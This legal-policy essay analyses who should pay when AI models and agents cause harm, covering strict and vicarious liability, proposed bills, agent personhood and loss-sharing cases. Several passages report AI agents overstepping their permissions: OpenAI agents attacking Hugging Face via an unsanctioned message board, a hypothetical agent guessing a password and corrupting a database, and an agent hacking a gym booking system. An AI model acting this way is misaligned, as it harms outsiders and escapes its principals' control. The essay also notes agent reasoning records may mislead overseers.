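Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they can't charge for all the good the models do. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer pays for the theft, while thousands of other students get much more from the lessons than they paid. The developer might then make the model refuse anything remotely risky, including questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

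Shavell and Weil would address this by having the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. That might allow the third project in the table to go ahead. But a subsidy for the company as a whole would not encourage it to answer the question about medicine, because it could refuse, reduce its liability and still keep the subsidy. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which seems unmanageable.

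This objection is strong against strict liability for every AI harm but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. The institute's bill is broader than it looks, however, because deaths can add up over a year. If a medical chatbot saved thousands of patients but caused 100 deaths in a year through plausible wrong diagnoses, its developer could be strictly liable for all 100. Counting only deaths from a single event or the same malfunction would largely solve this problem.

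Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that total insurance costs rise if developers must insure against injuries that many people's own policies already cover. Potential victims could then end up worse off unless AI also becomes much safer. This too matters most for ordinary injuries, because people's own policies are less likely to cover a catastrophe fully.

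Strict liability might also favour rich incumbents. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued that varied state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers, and Weil (2025) wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in reply. The institute's bill spares most small companies because they can't afford a training run large enough to reach its threshold. A new company just over the threshold would have less to lose than Google, so strict liability might restrain Google more than a reckless newcomer.

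### Causation and open-weight models

Under strict liability, victims need to prove only that the model caused their loss, not that a missing safeguard would probably have prevented it. Weil considers this a major advantage. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation once a victim has proved carelessness, for example when a company failed to warn of a danger and nobody can know whether the victim would have heeded the warning.

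Victims would still have to identify the model that was used. This is easier if the developer hosts the model, because the developer's servers can log what each user did. If criminals download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, there may be no evidence of which one they used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could therefore reduce its expected liability by releasing its model openly, even though that is riskier. Negligence law at least partly counteracts this, because a jury could find the open release itself careless.

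Developers of open-weight models would still face a heavy burden whenever victims could identify the model. Suppose a startup removes a model's safeguards and someone uses the altered version to attack a power grid. Under the institute's bill, the original developer could be liable for all the damage, while the startup would be exempt if it had never done a large enough training run. The original developer could only protect itself effectively by not publishing the model. That may be the right outcome for a model that can disable a power grid, but it would be a loss if the model mostly helped defenders find weaknesses that attackers could already find with other tools.

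## Treating an AI agent like an employee or a legal person

An employer may have to pay when an employee injures someone, even if it trained and supervised that employee perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, gives victims much of what strict liability would, without requiring a court to decide that the employer's business is abnormally dangerous. The rule does not currently apply when a company gives a clerk's job to an AI agent, and some lawyers and legislators want to change that.

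### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

American lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The victim has to prove that the person who caused the harm was an employee and committed a tort within the scope of employment. A worker is usually an employee if the employer has the right to control how the worker does the job. Businesses generally aren't liable for torts by independent contractors, such as an outside plumber.

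A courier who runs over a cyclist while making deliveries is acting within the scope of employment, but one who takes the van to the beach for the afternoon is not. Even a deliberate wrong can fall within that scope if the employee did it partly to serve the employer. The employer can't avoid liability just by showing that the employee broke a company rule.

Suppose a human clerk at the clothing retailer had handled the request for the coat. The clerk reads "whatever it takes", guesses the warehouse firm's password, enters its stock system and accidentally corrupts the database.

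| Question | Human clerk | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was there a legal duty to stay out of the stock system? | Yes, the same as everyone else's | No, because only legal persons have duties |
| Was going in a tort? | Yes, a deliberate interference with the firm's property | No, although it would be if a person did it |
| What is the evidence of intent? | Messages, testimony, the choice to guess a password | Perhaps the agent's written reasoning, but the law doesn't recognise intent in software |
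| Was it within the scope of employment? | Probably, since the clerk was serving a customer | The question doesn't arise |
| What must the firm prove about the retailer's own conduct? | Nothing | That the retailer was careless |

The retailer would probably owe the full $100,000 for the clerk's break-in, including the lost orders, because the usual limit on claims for economic loss applies mainly to negligence. If the AI agent had broken in instead and the retailer had been careful, the retailer would owe nothing.

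Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the Hugging Face attack, the result would read like an indictment containing a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The comparison fairly describes what the agents did, but it also adds the element that is missing in law, because a human employee would have known that these acts were wrong.

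The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. A company can still be liable for what its software does. Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot, which had misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount, was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. It didn't need to find the airline vicariously liable, because the airline itself had been careless about the information on its website. California's AB 316 also stops a defendant from blaming the AI, but it doesn't make the AI's act a tort.

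### Who would the employer be?

Even if an AI agent could commit a tort, a court would have to decide whose "employee" it was. That is easy in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. In the coat case, the retailer is the obvious candidate because the agent works in its name and earns it money, but the retailer controls only part of how the agent works. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that both the developer and the end user shape a model's behaviour, and that there are few precedents for deciding between them.

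Temporary work is a closer comparison than ordinary employment. If an employment agency lends a worker to a business and the worker injures someone, courts often ask whether the agency or the business controlled the task that went wrong. The *Restatement* favours holding liable whichever was better placed to prevent the injury. In the coat case that might be the retailer, which could have blocked the agent from unfamiliar systems, or the AI company, which could have trained the model not to guess passwords. Deciding which would require much of the same evidence as a negligence case, so vicarious liability would lose some of its simplicity.

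The customer controlled almost nothing and so fits the role of employer poorly. The answer is less clear for personal agents, like the one that allegedly hacked an Australian gym's booking system to get its user a place in a class. That agent worked only for the user, but a legislature might still hesitate to impose an employer's responsibilities on someone who typed one sentence.

### Giving AI agents legal duties

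The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, which would make it possible for software to commit a tort. It builds on an article that Ketan Ramakrishnan co-wrote, which says developers should design agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve. But no law currently applies to AI agents, so they have no legal duties of their own to follow.

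If agents had duties, the chain of liability would run as it does for a clerk:

1. The law forbids AI agents to enter computer systems without permission.
2. The retailer's agent enters the warehouse firm's system and so commits a tort.
3. The agent was doing the retailer's work, so the retailer pays.

The proposal refers only to the "human principals" of AI agents, meaning the people or companies that the agents act for. Here the principal seems most naturally to be the retailer, but both the retailer and the AI company could argue about this. Courts would also need to decide what counts as care or intent in software, since many torts depend on one or the other. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to develop new rules for this, and thinks they would do it better if they could consider AI agents directly instead of comparing them with people.

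### Asking what a human would have done

A simpler approach would be to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law and, if so, make the principal pay. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "Fictive Approach" and concedes that it has several advantages. It needs no new kind of legal actor, and it matches what people probably mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers also already reason this way about people with immunity. For example, the King of England can't be prosecuted, but one can still ask whether his actions would be crimes if he could be.

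The main objection is that AI agents do things no human can. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board before and during the Hugging Face attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack. A jury could treat the agents as one intruder, as 700, or as a conspiracy in which some members only passed messages. Each choice could lead to a different answer about who knew what.

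The comparison can also set the wrong standard of care. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages of technical documents in a minute and misses a warning on page 6,200. A human clerk might well be excused for missing it, but perhaps an agent that can remember every page should not be. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that courts should start by judging autonomous machines against a reasonable person and raise the standard once machines become safer than people. Abbott preferred this to strict liability because his approach would reward manufacturers for automating tasks that machines do more safely than people.

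The Institute for Law & AI also points out that a human can't break a law written only for AI. If a statute required agents to identify themselves as AI, it would make no sense to ask whether a human would have violated it. But a legislature could avoid this problem by placing the duty on the company that runs the agent.

Comparing an AI agent to a person is probably good enough for deciding who pays in most cases. People also guess passwords, for example, and juries can judge that. A legislature could adopt this approach in one sentence, by making a business liable for its AI agent's acts as if an employee had done them. The law could name the deployer, the developer or both as the liable business, which would also settle who the principal is.

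A Senate bill would hold some AI agents to a human standard. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to a June summary from Warner's office (2026), agents that act with a user's authority would have to show the care, skill and diligence of an "ordinarily prudent person", follow the user's directions and keep real-time records. They also couldn't do anything that would foreseeably harm the user. Agents would owe these duties to the user, much as a lawyer owes duties to a client, so the duties wouldn't clearly help the gym or whoever lost the place in the class. The records might help if a court ordered the user or the agent's provider to hand them over.

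### Using the agent's design as evidence

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2026) want the law to keep treating AI agents as property. In *Operational Agency*, they propose that courts use three observable features of a system as evidence about the people behind it. The table applies these features to the coat case.

| Feature | Stands in for | What a court might examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Whether the agent kept trying to get the coat after the stock system refused it entry |
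| Predictive processing | Foresight | Whether its plans included the chance of damaging the database |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Whether anything should have stopped it from guessing passwords |

A second tool, a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, shows how each one contributed. The court then divides culpability among developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners (companies that train an existing model further for a particular purpose). Under this framework, the court doesn't need to identify a single principal. The AI company might be responsible for a model that rarely gives up, the retailer for the missing approval step, and the customer for very little.

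In Mukherjee and Chang's example of the problem, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Current law makes it hard to hold anyone liable. The user didn't copy anything, didn't know about the copying, and had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can cite a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that protected the makers of video recorders because people also used them lawfully. That defense would be weaker if there were evidence that the first agent planned the copying and that its developer had built nothing to prevent it.

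The framework's strongest part, examining safeguards, is also its least original, because courts already do this in negligence cases. Its stand-in for intent is much weaker. An agent's relentless pursuit of a coat shows that somebody trained a persistent model, but not that anybody wanted a break-in. Mukherjee and Chang also draw on the innocent-agent doctrine, under which someone who gets a child to steal is guilty of the theft. The doctrine works well against a criminal who sends an AI agent to steal from a bank account, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to go there.

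The evidence may also mislead. An agent's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its behaviour, and developers would have a reason to train models whose records look harmless.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced. Hawley had promoted it at the hearing where Ohm spoke, the day before the announcement. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

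The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law, which is hard to apply when no employee intended a break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, summarizes its terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

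The test for operators is hard to interpret. If it means that the agent was reckless, the statute would need to explain how an agent's behavior compares with a person's, because recklessness is a human state of mind. If it instead means that the operator was reckless, prosecutors would have a more familiar task. In the coat case, the retailer is probably the operator, and it would escape liability under either reading unless it had some warning about the passwords.

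The developer test is clearer and much stricter. Every leading developer tests its models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing about them. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That standard is close to ordinary negligence but carries criminal penalties. Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for serious offences, so developers would have a good argument that prison is too harsh.

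The developer's liability would still depend on its own failure, so this is not vicarious liability. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe the warehouse firm nothing. But if the developer had been careless, the firm might recover more than in an ordinary negligence case, because the Act's definition of loss includes the cost of restoring data and revenue lost while a system is down. That could cover both the $30,000 and the $70,000. The Act currently bars civil claims over negligently designed software, so Congress would probably have to change that too.

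Lawyers disagree about whether the Act should be amended. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring charges under the present law. He doubted that a change would help, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the existing law may already cover later incidents, since only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. However, a company could know that a break-in might happen without intending one.

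### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released her draft strict liability bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The warehouse firm and Hugging Face are such third parties.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
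| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Amended federal hacking law | Civil claim by people harmed by an AI agent |
| Who is liable | Operators and developers | Developers |
| State of mind | Operator: knowledge. Developer: knew or should have known that the agent could hack | None, since even a careful developer is liable |
| Consequences | Criminal penalties and damages | Damages |
| Defences | None reported, but reasonable safeguards would defeat a case against a developer | None reported |

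The CLAIM Act comes closer to an employer's liability, because the company pays even if it was careful. But it places that liability on the developer rather than the retailer, which would be the employer in this comparison. Holding the developer liable makes sense if the aim is safer models, since the developer can fix a tendency to guess passwords for every customer at once. It makes less sense if the retailer caused the harm by connecting the agent to systems the agent didn't need. Unless the final text reduces a developer's liability for a deployer's mistakes, the developer would pay the warehouse firm first and argue with the retailer later over who should bear the loss.

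Neither bill makes liability depend on the agent committing a tort, nor does the AI LEAD Act, which treats AI systems as products. Congress can therefore make companies pay for harm their agents cause without deciding whether software can have legal duties.

### Making the AI agent a legal person

A more radical idea is to let the victim sue the agent itself. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it.

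Legal personhood for AI agents has a precedent in companies, which are also legal persons without bodies. But a company usually has assets. An AI agent has none unless somebody gives it some, so the warehouse firm could win its case and collect nothing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), warning that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. For example, a developer might give each risky agent its own nearly empty account. Developers can already try this with subsidiaries, but courts sometimes make a parent company pay when it has abused a subsidiary.

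Roman law had an arrangement between the two extremes. Slaves had no legal personality, but an owner could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund to manage and trade with. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, the owner was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other business connected with the fund. Under the same rule, if the retailer gave its AI agent a $20,000 fund, the warehouse firm could recover at most $20,000 of its $100,000 unless the retailer had ordered the break-in. The rule would protect victims only if the fund were large enough, and the retailer would prefer a small one.

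The *peculium* is also a better model for contracts than for accidents. When a slave injured someone or damaged property, the Roman owner could usually choose either to pay for the harm or to hand the slave over to the victim. The warehouse firm would get very little value from a copy of the agent that corrupted its database.

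## Dividing a loss among developers, deployers and users

When an AI system causes harm, several companies and people have usually contributed to it, and someone has to decide how much each pays. Most sides in this debate agree that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but they disagree about who that is.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose sparks from a train set fire to a farmer's crops. The railway could prevent the fires for $100, while the farmer would have to spend $1,000. If the railway has to pay for burnt crops, it will spend the $100. Lawyers call the railway the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least-cost avoider".

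The principle is harder to apply to the coat case, in which a retailer's AI agent guessed a password and corrupted a warehouse firm's database. Suppose 10,000 retailers rent the same agent. Each could have a clerk approve logins to unfamiliar systems, for $2,000 a year. Or the AI company could retrain the model not to guess passwords, for $5 million a year. If both precautions work equally well, the yearly costs are:

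| Precaution | Direct cost | Cost of refusing legitimate tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every retailer adds an approval step | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| The AI company retrains the model, with no side effects | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| The AI company retrains the model, which then refuses some legitimate tasks | $5 million | $30 million | $35 million |

A court that looked at only one retailer would compare the retailer's $2,000 cost with the AI company's $5 million and blame the retailer. Across all 10,000 retailers, that cost comes to $20 million, so the AI company is the cheapest avoider unless retraining makes the agent much less useful. People can therefore agree that the cheapest avoider should bear the loss and still disagree about who that is, because they count different costs.

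### Making users answer for what they ask for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) accepts in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that developers are better placed than users to change a system's design, but argues that many such changes would be too broad and make the system less useful. Its example is an app that normally refuses to produce illegal content but produces it after repeated manipulative prompts. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might have to make the app refuse whole subjects or give everyone blander answers.

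The venture capital firm a16z proposes a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for "prompted outputs". A victim could overcome this presumption when the developer is clearly responsible, for instance because it deliberately designed a product for wrongdoing. a16z also wants several liability (each defendant pays only for its own share of the harm), a deadline for lawsuits that runs from a product's release, and possibly caps on damages.

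The presumption works well for a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing fake bank email, but badly for the coat case. There, the customer typed a prompt and the retailer's instructions to the agent were also a prompt, but neither asked for a break-in. The presumption would also let developers win many cases before the two sides exchange evidence. That would save a startup money, but victims often need the developer's own records to show that it was at fault.

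Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and its founders are major donors to Leading the Future. The firm's concern for small companies may be sincere, but the presumption would protect Google just as much.

Pearson's *Whodunit?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and proposes to shield users from negligence claims. In one example, an elderly blogger unknowingly publishes a scandalous story that an AI system made up. The blogger would not be liable for this honest mistake, but someone who published such a story intentionally or recklessly would be. Pearson expects companies to respond by filtering out careless uses. But the shield would also protect a user who ignored clear warnings, unless that counted as reckless.

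### Making each company answer for what it controls

BSA, a software trade group that joined the campaign against the EU's AI Liability Directive, wants to hold each business responsible for what it can control. According to BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, a developer can assess the risks of training a model, while a deployer best understands how people use it. The group supports duties of care that differ by role and opposes product liability and strict liability.

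BSA argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and makes customers ill, it would make no sense to blame the company that supplied the eggs. That is right, and the supplier wouldn't normally be liable under product liability law, because eggs that are safe once cooked are not defective. But an AI agent that guesses passwords is more like an egg that sometimes stays dangerous after proper cooking.

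"Control" is also open to dispute. In the coat case, both the AI company and the retailer could have prevented the break-in. It is reasonable for each to owe a duty of care, but a jury would still have to decide what percentage of the loss each should bear.

Others would put most of the responsibility on developers. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. The App Association, which represents small software companies, would assign responsibility by each party's knowledge and ability to reduce the risk. This neutral-sounding rule would usually favour the association's members, who tend to know less about a model than the company that trained it.

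### A model of developers and operators

If a developer and a business using its AI can both reduce a risk, making one of them pay for the harm can weaken the other's reason to reduce it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. It uses the term "operator" for the person or business using the AI, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or an engineer designing a bridge.

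1. The developer decides how much to invest in reliability, which the operator can't observe, and sets a price.
2. The operator decides whether to buy the AI, which then recommends for or against a risky project.
3. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, though the check misses some errors.
4. The operator goes ahead or doesn't. If the project goes wrong, it harms other people, and the law decides who compensates them.

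With probability p, the AI has sound information and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its recommendation is no better than a coin flip. The chance of a correct recommendation is therefore

p + (1 − p) ÷ 2

so an AI with a reliability of 60% recommends correctly 80% of the time.

If the operator is liable, it makes the right decisions about checking and whether to go ahead. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because buyers won't pay extra for what they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the operator may become careless because the developer will pay.

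The paper illustrates this with a project that earns the operator 4 and has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it does, it costs other people 20 and damages the operator's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these numbers and the paper's assumption about the cost of improving reliability, its formulas give the results below. "Value" means the combined expected profit of the developer and the operator after they compensate any victims.

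| Reliability without investment | Reliability if the developer is liable | Value if the operator is liable | Value if the developer is liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 55% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

In this example, operator liability is better if the AI's reliability without investment is below about 65%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better only if checking is worth its cost and the AI is neither very unreliable nor very reliable. Above a certain level of reliability, developer liability is always better, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

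Some other results are less intuitive. If operators become better at catching errors, the developer may invest too little in avoiding them. An operator that isn't liable can also be too cautious. It may decide not to use the AI at all because it expects to skip the check for errors and fears that a missed one would damage its reputation.

The model also covers a compromise in which the developer pays if the operator checked, and the operator pays if it did not. This can lead to too much checking, since some operators will check only to avoid liability. Courts also have to find out whether the operator checked.

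The conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that buyers can't see the developer's investment. If they could, making the deployer liable would give both sides the right incentives, because the developer could charge more for a more reliable system. Trustworthy public test results would therefore strengthen the case for holding deployers liable.

The model also assumes that a person makes the final decision. That fits a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis, but an AI agent may enter another company's system with nobody watching. Unless the retailer has added an approval step, there is no human check that operator liability could encourage. This strengthens the case for making the developer pay.

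### A $1 billion loss

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can afford to compensate the victims. That may be false in a large disaster. Suppose an AI agent causes a $1 billion loss to people who did nothing wrong. A jury finds the developer 50% responsible, the deployer 40% and the user 10%. The developer can pay any amount, the deployer has only $100 million, and the user has nothing.

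| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 50% | $500 million | $500 million | $900 million |
| Deployer | 40% | $400 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| User | 10% | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| **Victims receive** | | | **$600 million** | **$1 billion** |

Under joint and several liability, the developer pays an extra $400 million. Of this, $300 million is the part of the deployer's share that it can't afford, and $100 million is the user's share. Neither the deployer nor the user has any money left to repay the developer.

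The developer can fairly complain that it caused half the harm and paid for 90% of it, but the victims caused none of it and would otherwise lose $400 million. Someone has to bear the share that the deployer can't pay, and it seems fairer to choose a company that was at fault. Joint and several liability also gives the developer a reason to check whether its customers are careful and can pay for their mistakes. Under several liability, selling to a reckless business with no assets costs the developer less.

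The venture capital firm a16z objects that startups would suffer most from large judgments for harms they only partly caused. Joint and several liability could bankrupt a startup that is 10% at fault but is the only party with money.

In states that apply joint and several liability only to defendants with more than half the fault, a difference in fault too small for anyone to measure could change what the developer pays by $400 million. At exactly 50%, the developer would pay $500 million. If the jury moved one percentage point from the deployer to the developer, the developer would pay $900 million.

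Andreessen Horowitz's presumption would have the most drastic effect. If the court held that the user alone was responsible, the victims would receive nothing.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide blame for a crash between a developer, Tesla, and a user of its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

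In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The victims' losses came to about $129 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those amounts add up to 33% of $129 million, so they must be Tesla's share of the losses.

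Tesla owed only that share because Florida uses several liability. The Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), the state's statute, applies the rule to product liability as well as negligence. It also lets a jury assign fault to someone who isn't a defendant, as the jury did with McGee, who had already settled. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the rest of the $129 million, minus whatever McGee had paid.

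The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla was a third at fault but owed almost twice the victims' total losses, because several liability limits a company's share of compensation and didn't limit the punitive damages.

Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, says that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Three other business groups joined the brief, including NetChoice, which had opposed Illinois's AI safety law.

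The victims argued that Tesla could have designed the car to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, check with a camera that they were paying attention, or brake for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road can cause crashes when the car reacts to a danger that isn't there.

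If the law put the whole loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily, Tesla might have won, since McGee only had to leave the phone on the floor. But drivers will always drop phones, and a change to Autopilot would protect people from all such drivers. By dividing fault, the jury could take both precautions into account.

The result would be different if McGee had been the one injured. Florida law now bars claims by anyone more than 50% responsible for their own harm, and Marquette University Law School notes that a driver in a similar position would recover nothing in most states. An adult who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could also recover nothing if a jury found them 51% to blame.

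Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total award to about $170 million. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December.

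A Florida bill that died in committee in March 2026 would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that one of Tesla's lobbying firms, the Southern Group, had recently begun lobbying on this kind of liability. A political committee tied to the firm also gave $25,000 to the attorney general's fundraising committee about three weeks before his office filed its brief. The firm has many clients, and nothing shows that the gift was about Tesla.

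### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Air Canada case involved a deployer but didn't raise the question of dividing fault. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said passengers could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page on the same website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied later, but the airline refused.

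Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. The British Columbia tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

The airline could clearly have prevented the error most easily. It knew its own discount rules and could test the chatbot against them, while Moffatt would have had to double-check every answer. The tribunal didn't consider whether the company that built the chatbot should share the loss, because Moffatt had no need to sue it. In most small claims, the customer will probably sue the business they dealt with, and the business will decide whether a few hundred dollars is worth a dispute with its supplier. The decision came from a small-claims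 tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software supplier Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

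US discrimination law mainly applies to employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ the plaintiff. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because he hadn't shown that it recruited candidates. But it allowed his claim that Workday was its customers' "agent", because he had plausibly alleged that they gave it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). That claim relies on three federal statutes, cited in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), that define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

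Unlike vicarious liability, this theory could make the agent itself liable, and its customers could be liable too. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the July 2024 ruling could expand liability for both AI vendors and employers. Its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court partly wanted to avoid loopholes.

The cheapest-avoider principle supports the ruling. An employer with 40 applicants has too few to tell whether a tool disadvantages older people, whereas Workday can look for that pattern across millions of applications. But an employer can choose settings that make the tool worse, so Workday shouldn't always bear the whole loss.

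In 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, HR Dive reports. In June 2026 it let Mobley argue that the software relies on signs such as employment gaps, which can reflect a disability, according to the law firm FMG. The June ruling decided Workday's motion to dismiss, Duane Morris notes, so nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

The court has also ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts possible claims against those employers and disputes over which company promised to cover the other's losses.

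### How contracts move the loss

A contract can change who pays for a loss, even after a jury has divided the fault. Suppose the jury in the coat case splits the warehouse firm's $100,000 loss equally between the retailer and the AI company. Under joint and several liability, the firm collects the full amount from the retailer, whose contract with the AI company may then determine how much it can recover from that company.

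| What the contract provides | Retailer recovers | Retailer's final cost | AI company's final cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about liability | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The AI company's liability is capped at a year's fees of $12,000 | $12,000 | $88,000 | $12,000 |
| The retailer indemnifies the AI company | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The AI company indemnifies the retailer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

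The warehouse firm gets its $100,000 in every row. If the two companies know the risks and have similar bargaining power, there is little reason to object. They can even correct a bad legal rule by moving liability to whichever of them can prevent the harm more cheaply. But a small retailer usually has to accept the AI company's standard terms or do without the product.

An indemnity can also hurt victims who never signed the contract. In the $1 billion case under several liability, suppose the deployer had promised to cover the developer's losses. It would then owe $400 million to the victims and $500 million to the developer, but have only $100 million. If both claims rank equally in its bankruptcy, the victims would get about $44 million and the developer $56 million. The victims' total would fall from $600 million to $544 million. The AI LEAD Act's limits on contract terms and the model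 bills that void developers' indemnities would prevent at least some of these results.

Some developers take on liability by contract. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a promise like this encourages customers to use the product and gives Microsoft a reason to invest in avoiding infringement, because it will have to pay for any that occurs.

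Terms of use divide losses between a company and its individual users in the same way, usually in the company's favour. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited what the company owes a user to $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever is greater. Courts don't always enforce such limits. In England, for example, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Developers also tell users to check their chatbots' answers. This warning may reduce what a user can claim, but it doesn't reduce the claim of an outsider who never saw it.

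### When someone modifies an open-weight model

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model with safeguards. A startup retrains it as a shopping agent, weakening the safeguards. A retailer rents the agent from the startup, and the agent breaks into a warehouse firm's system. The original developer never dealt with the startup or the retailer and can't withdraw the model.

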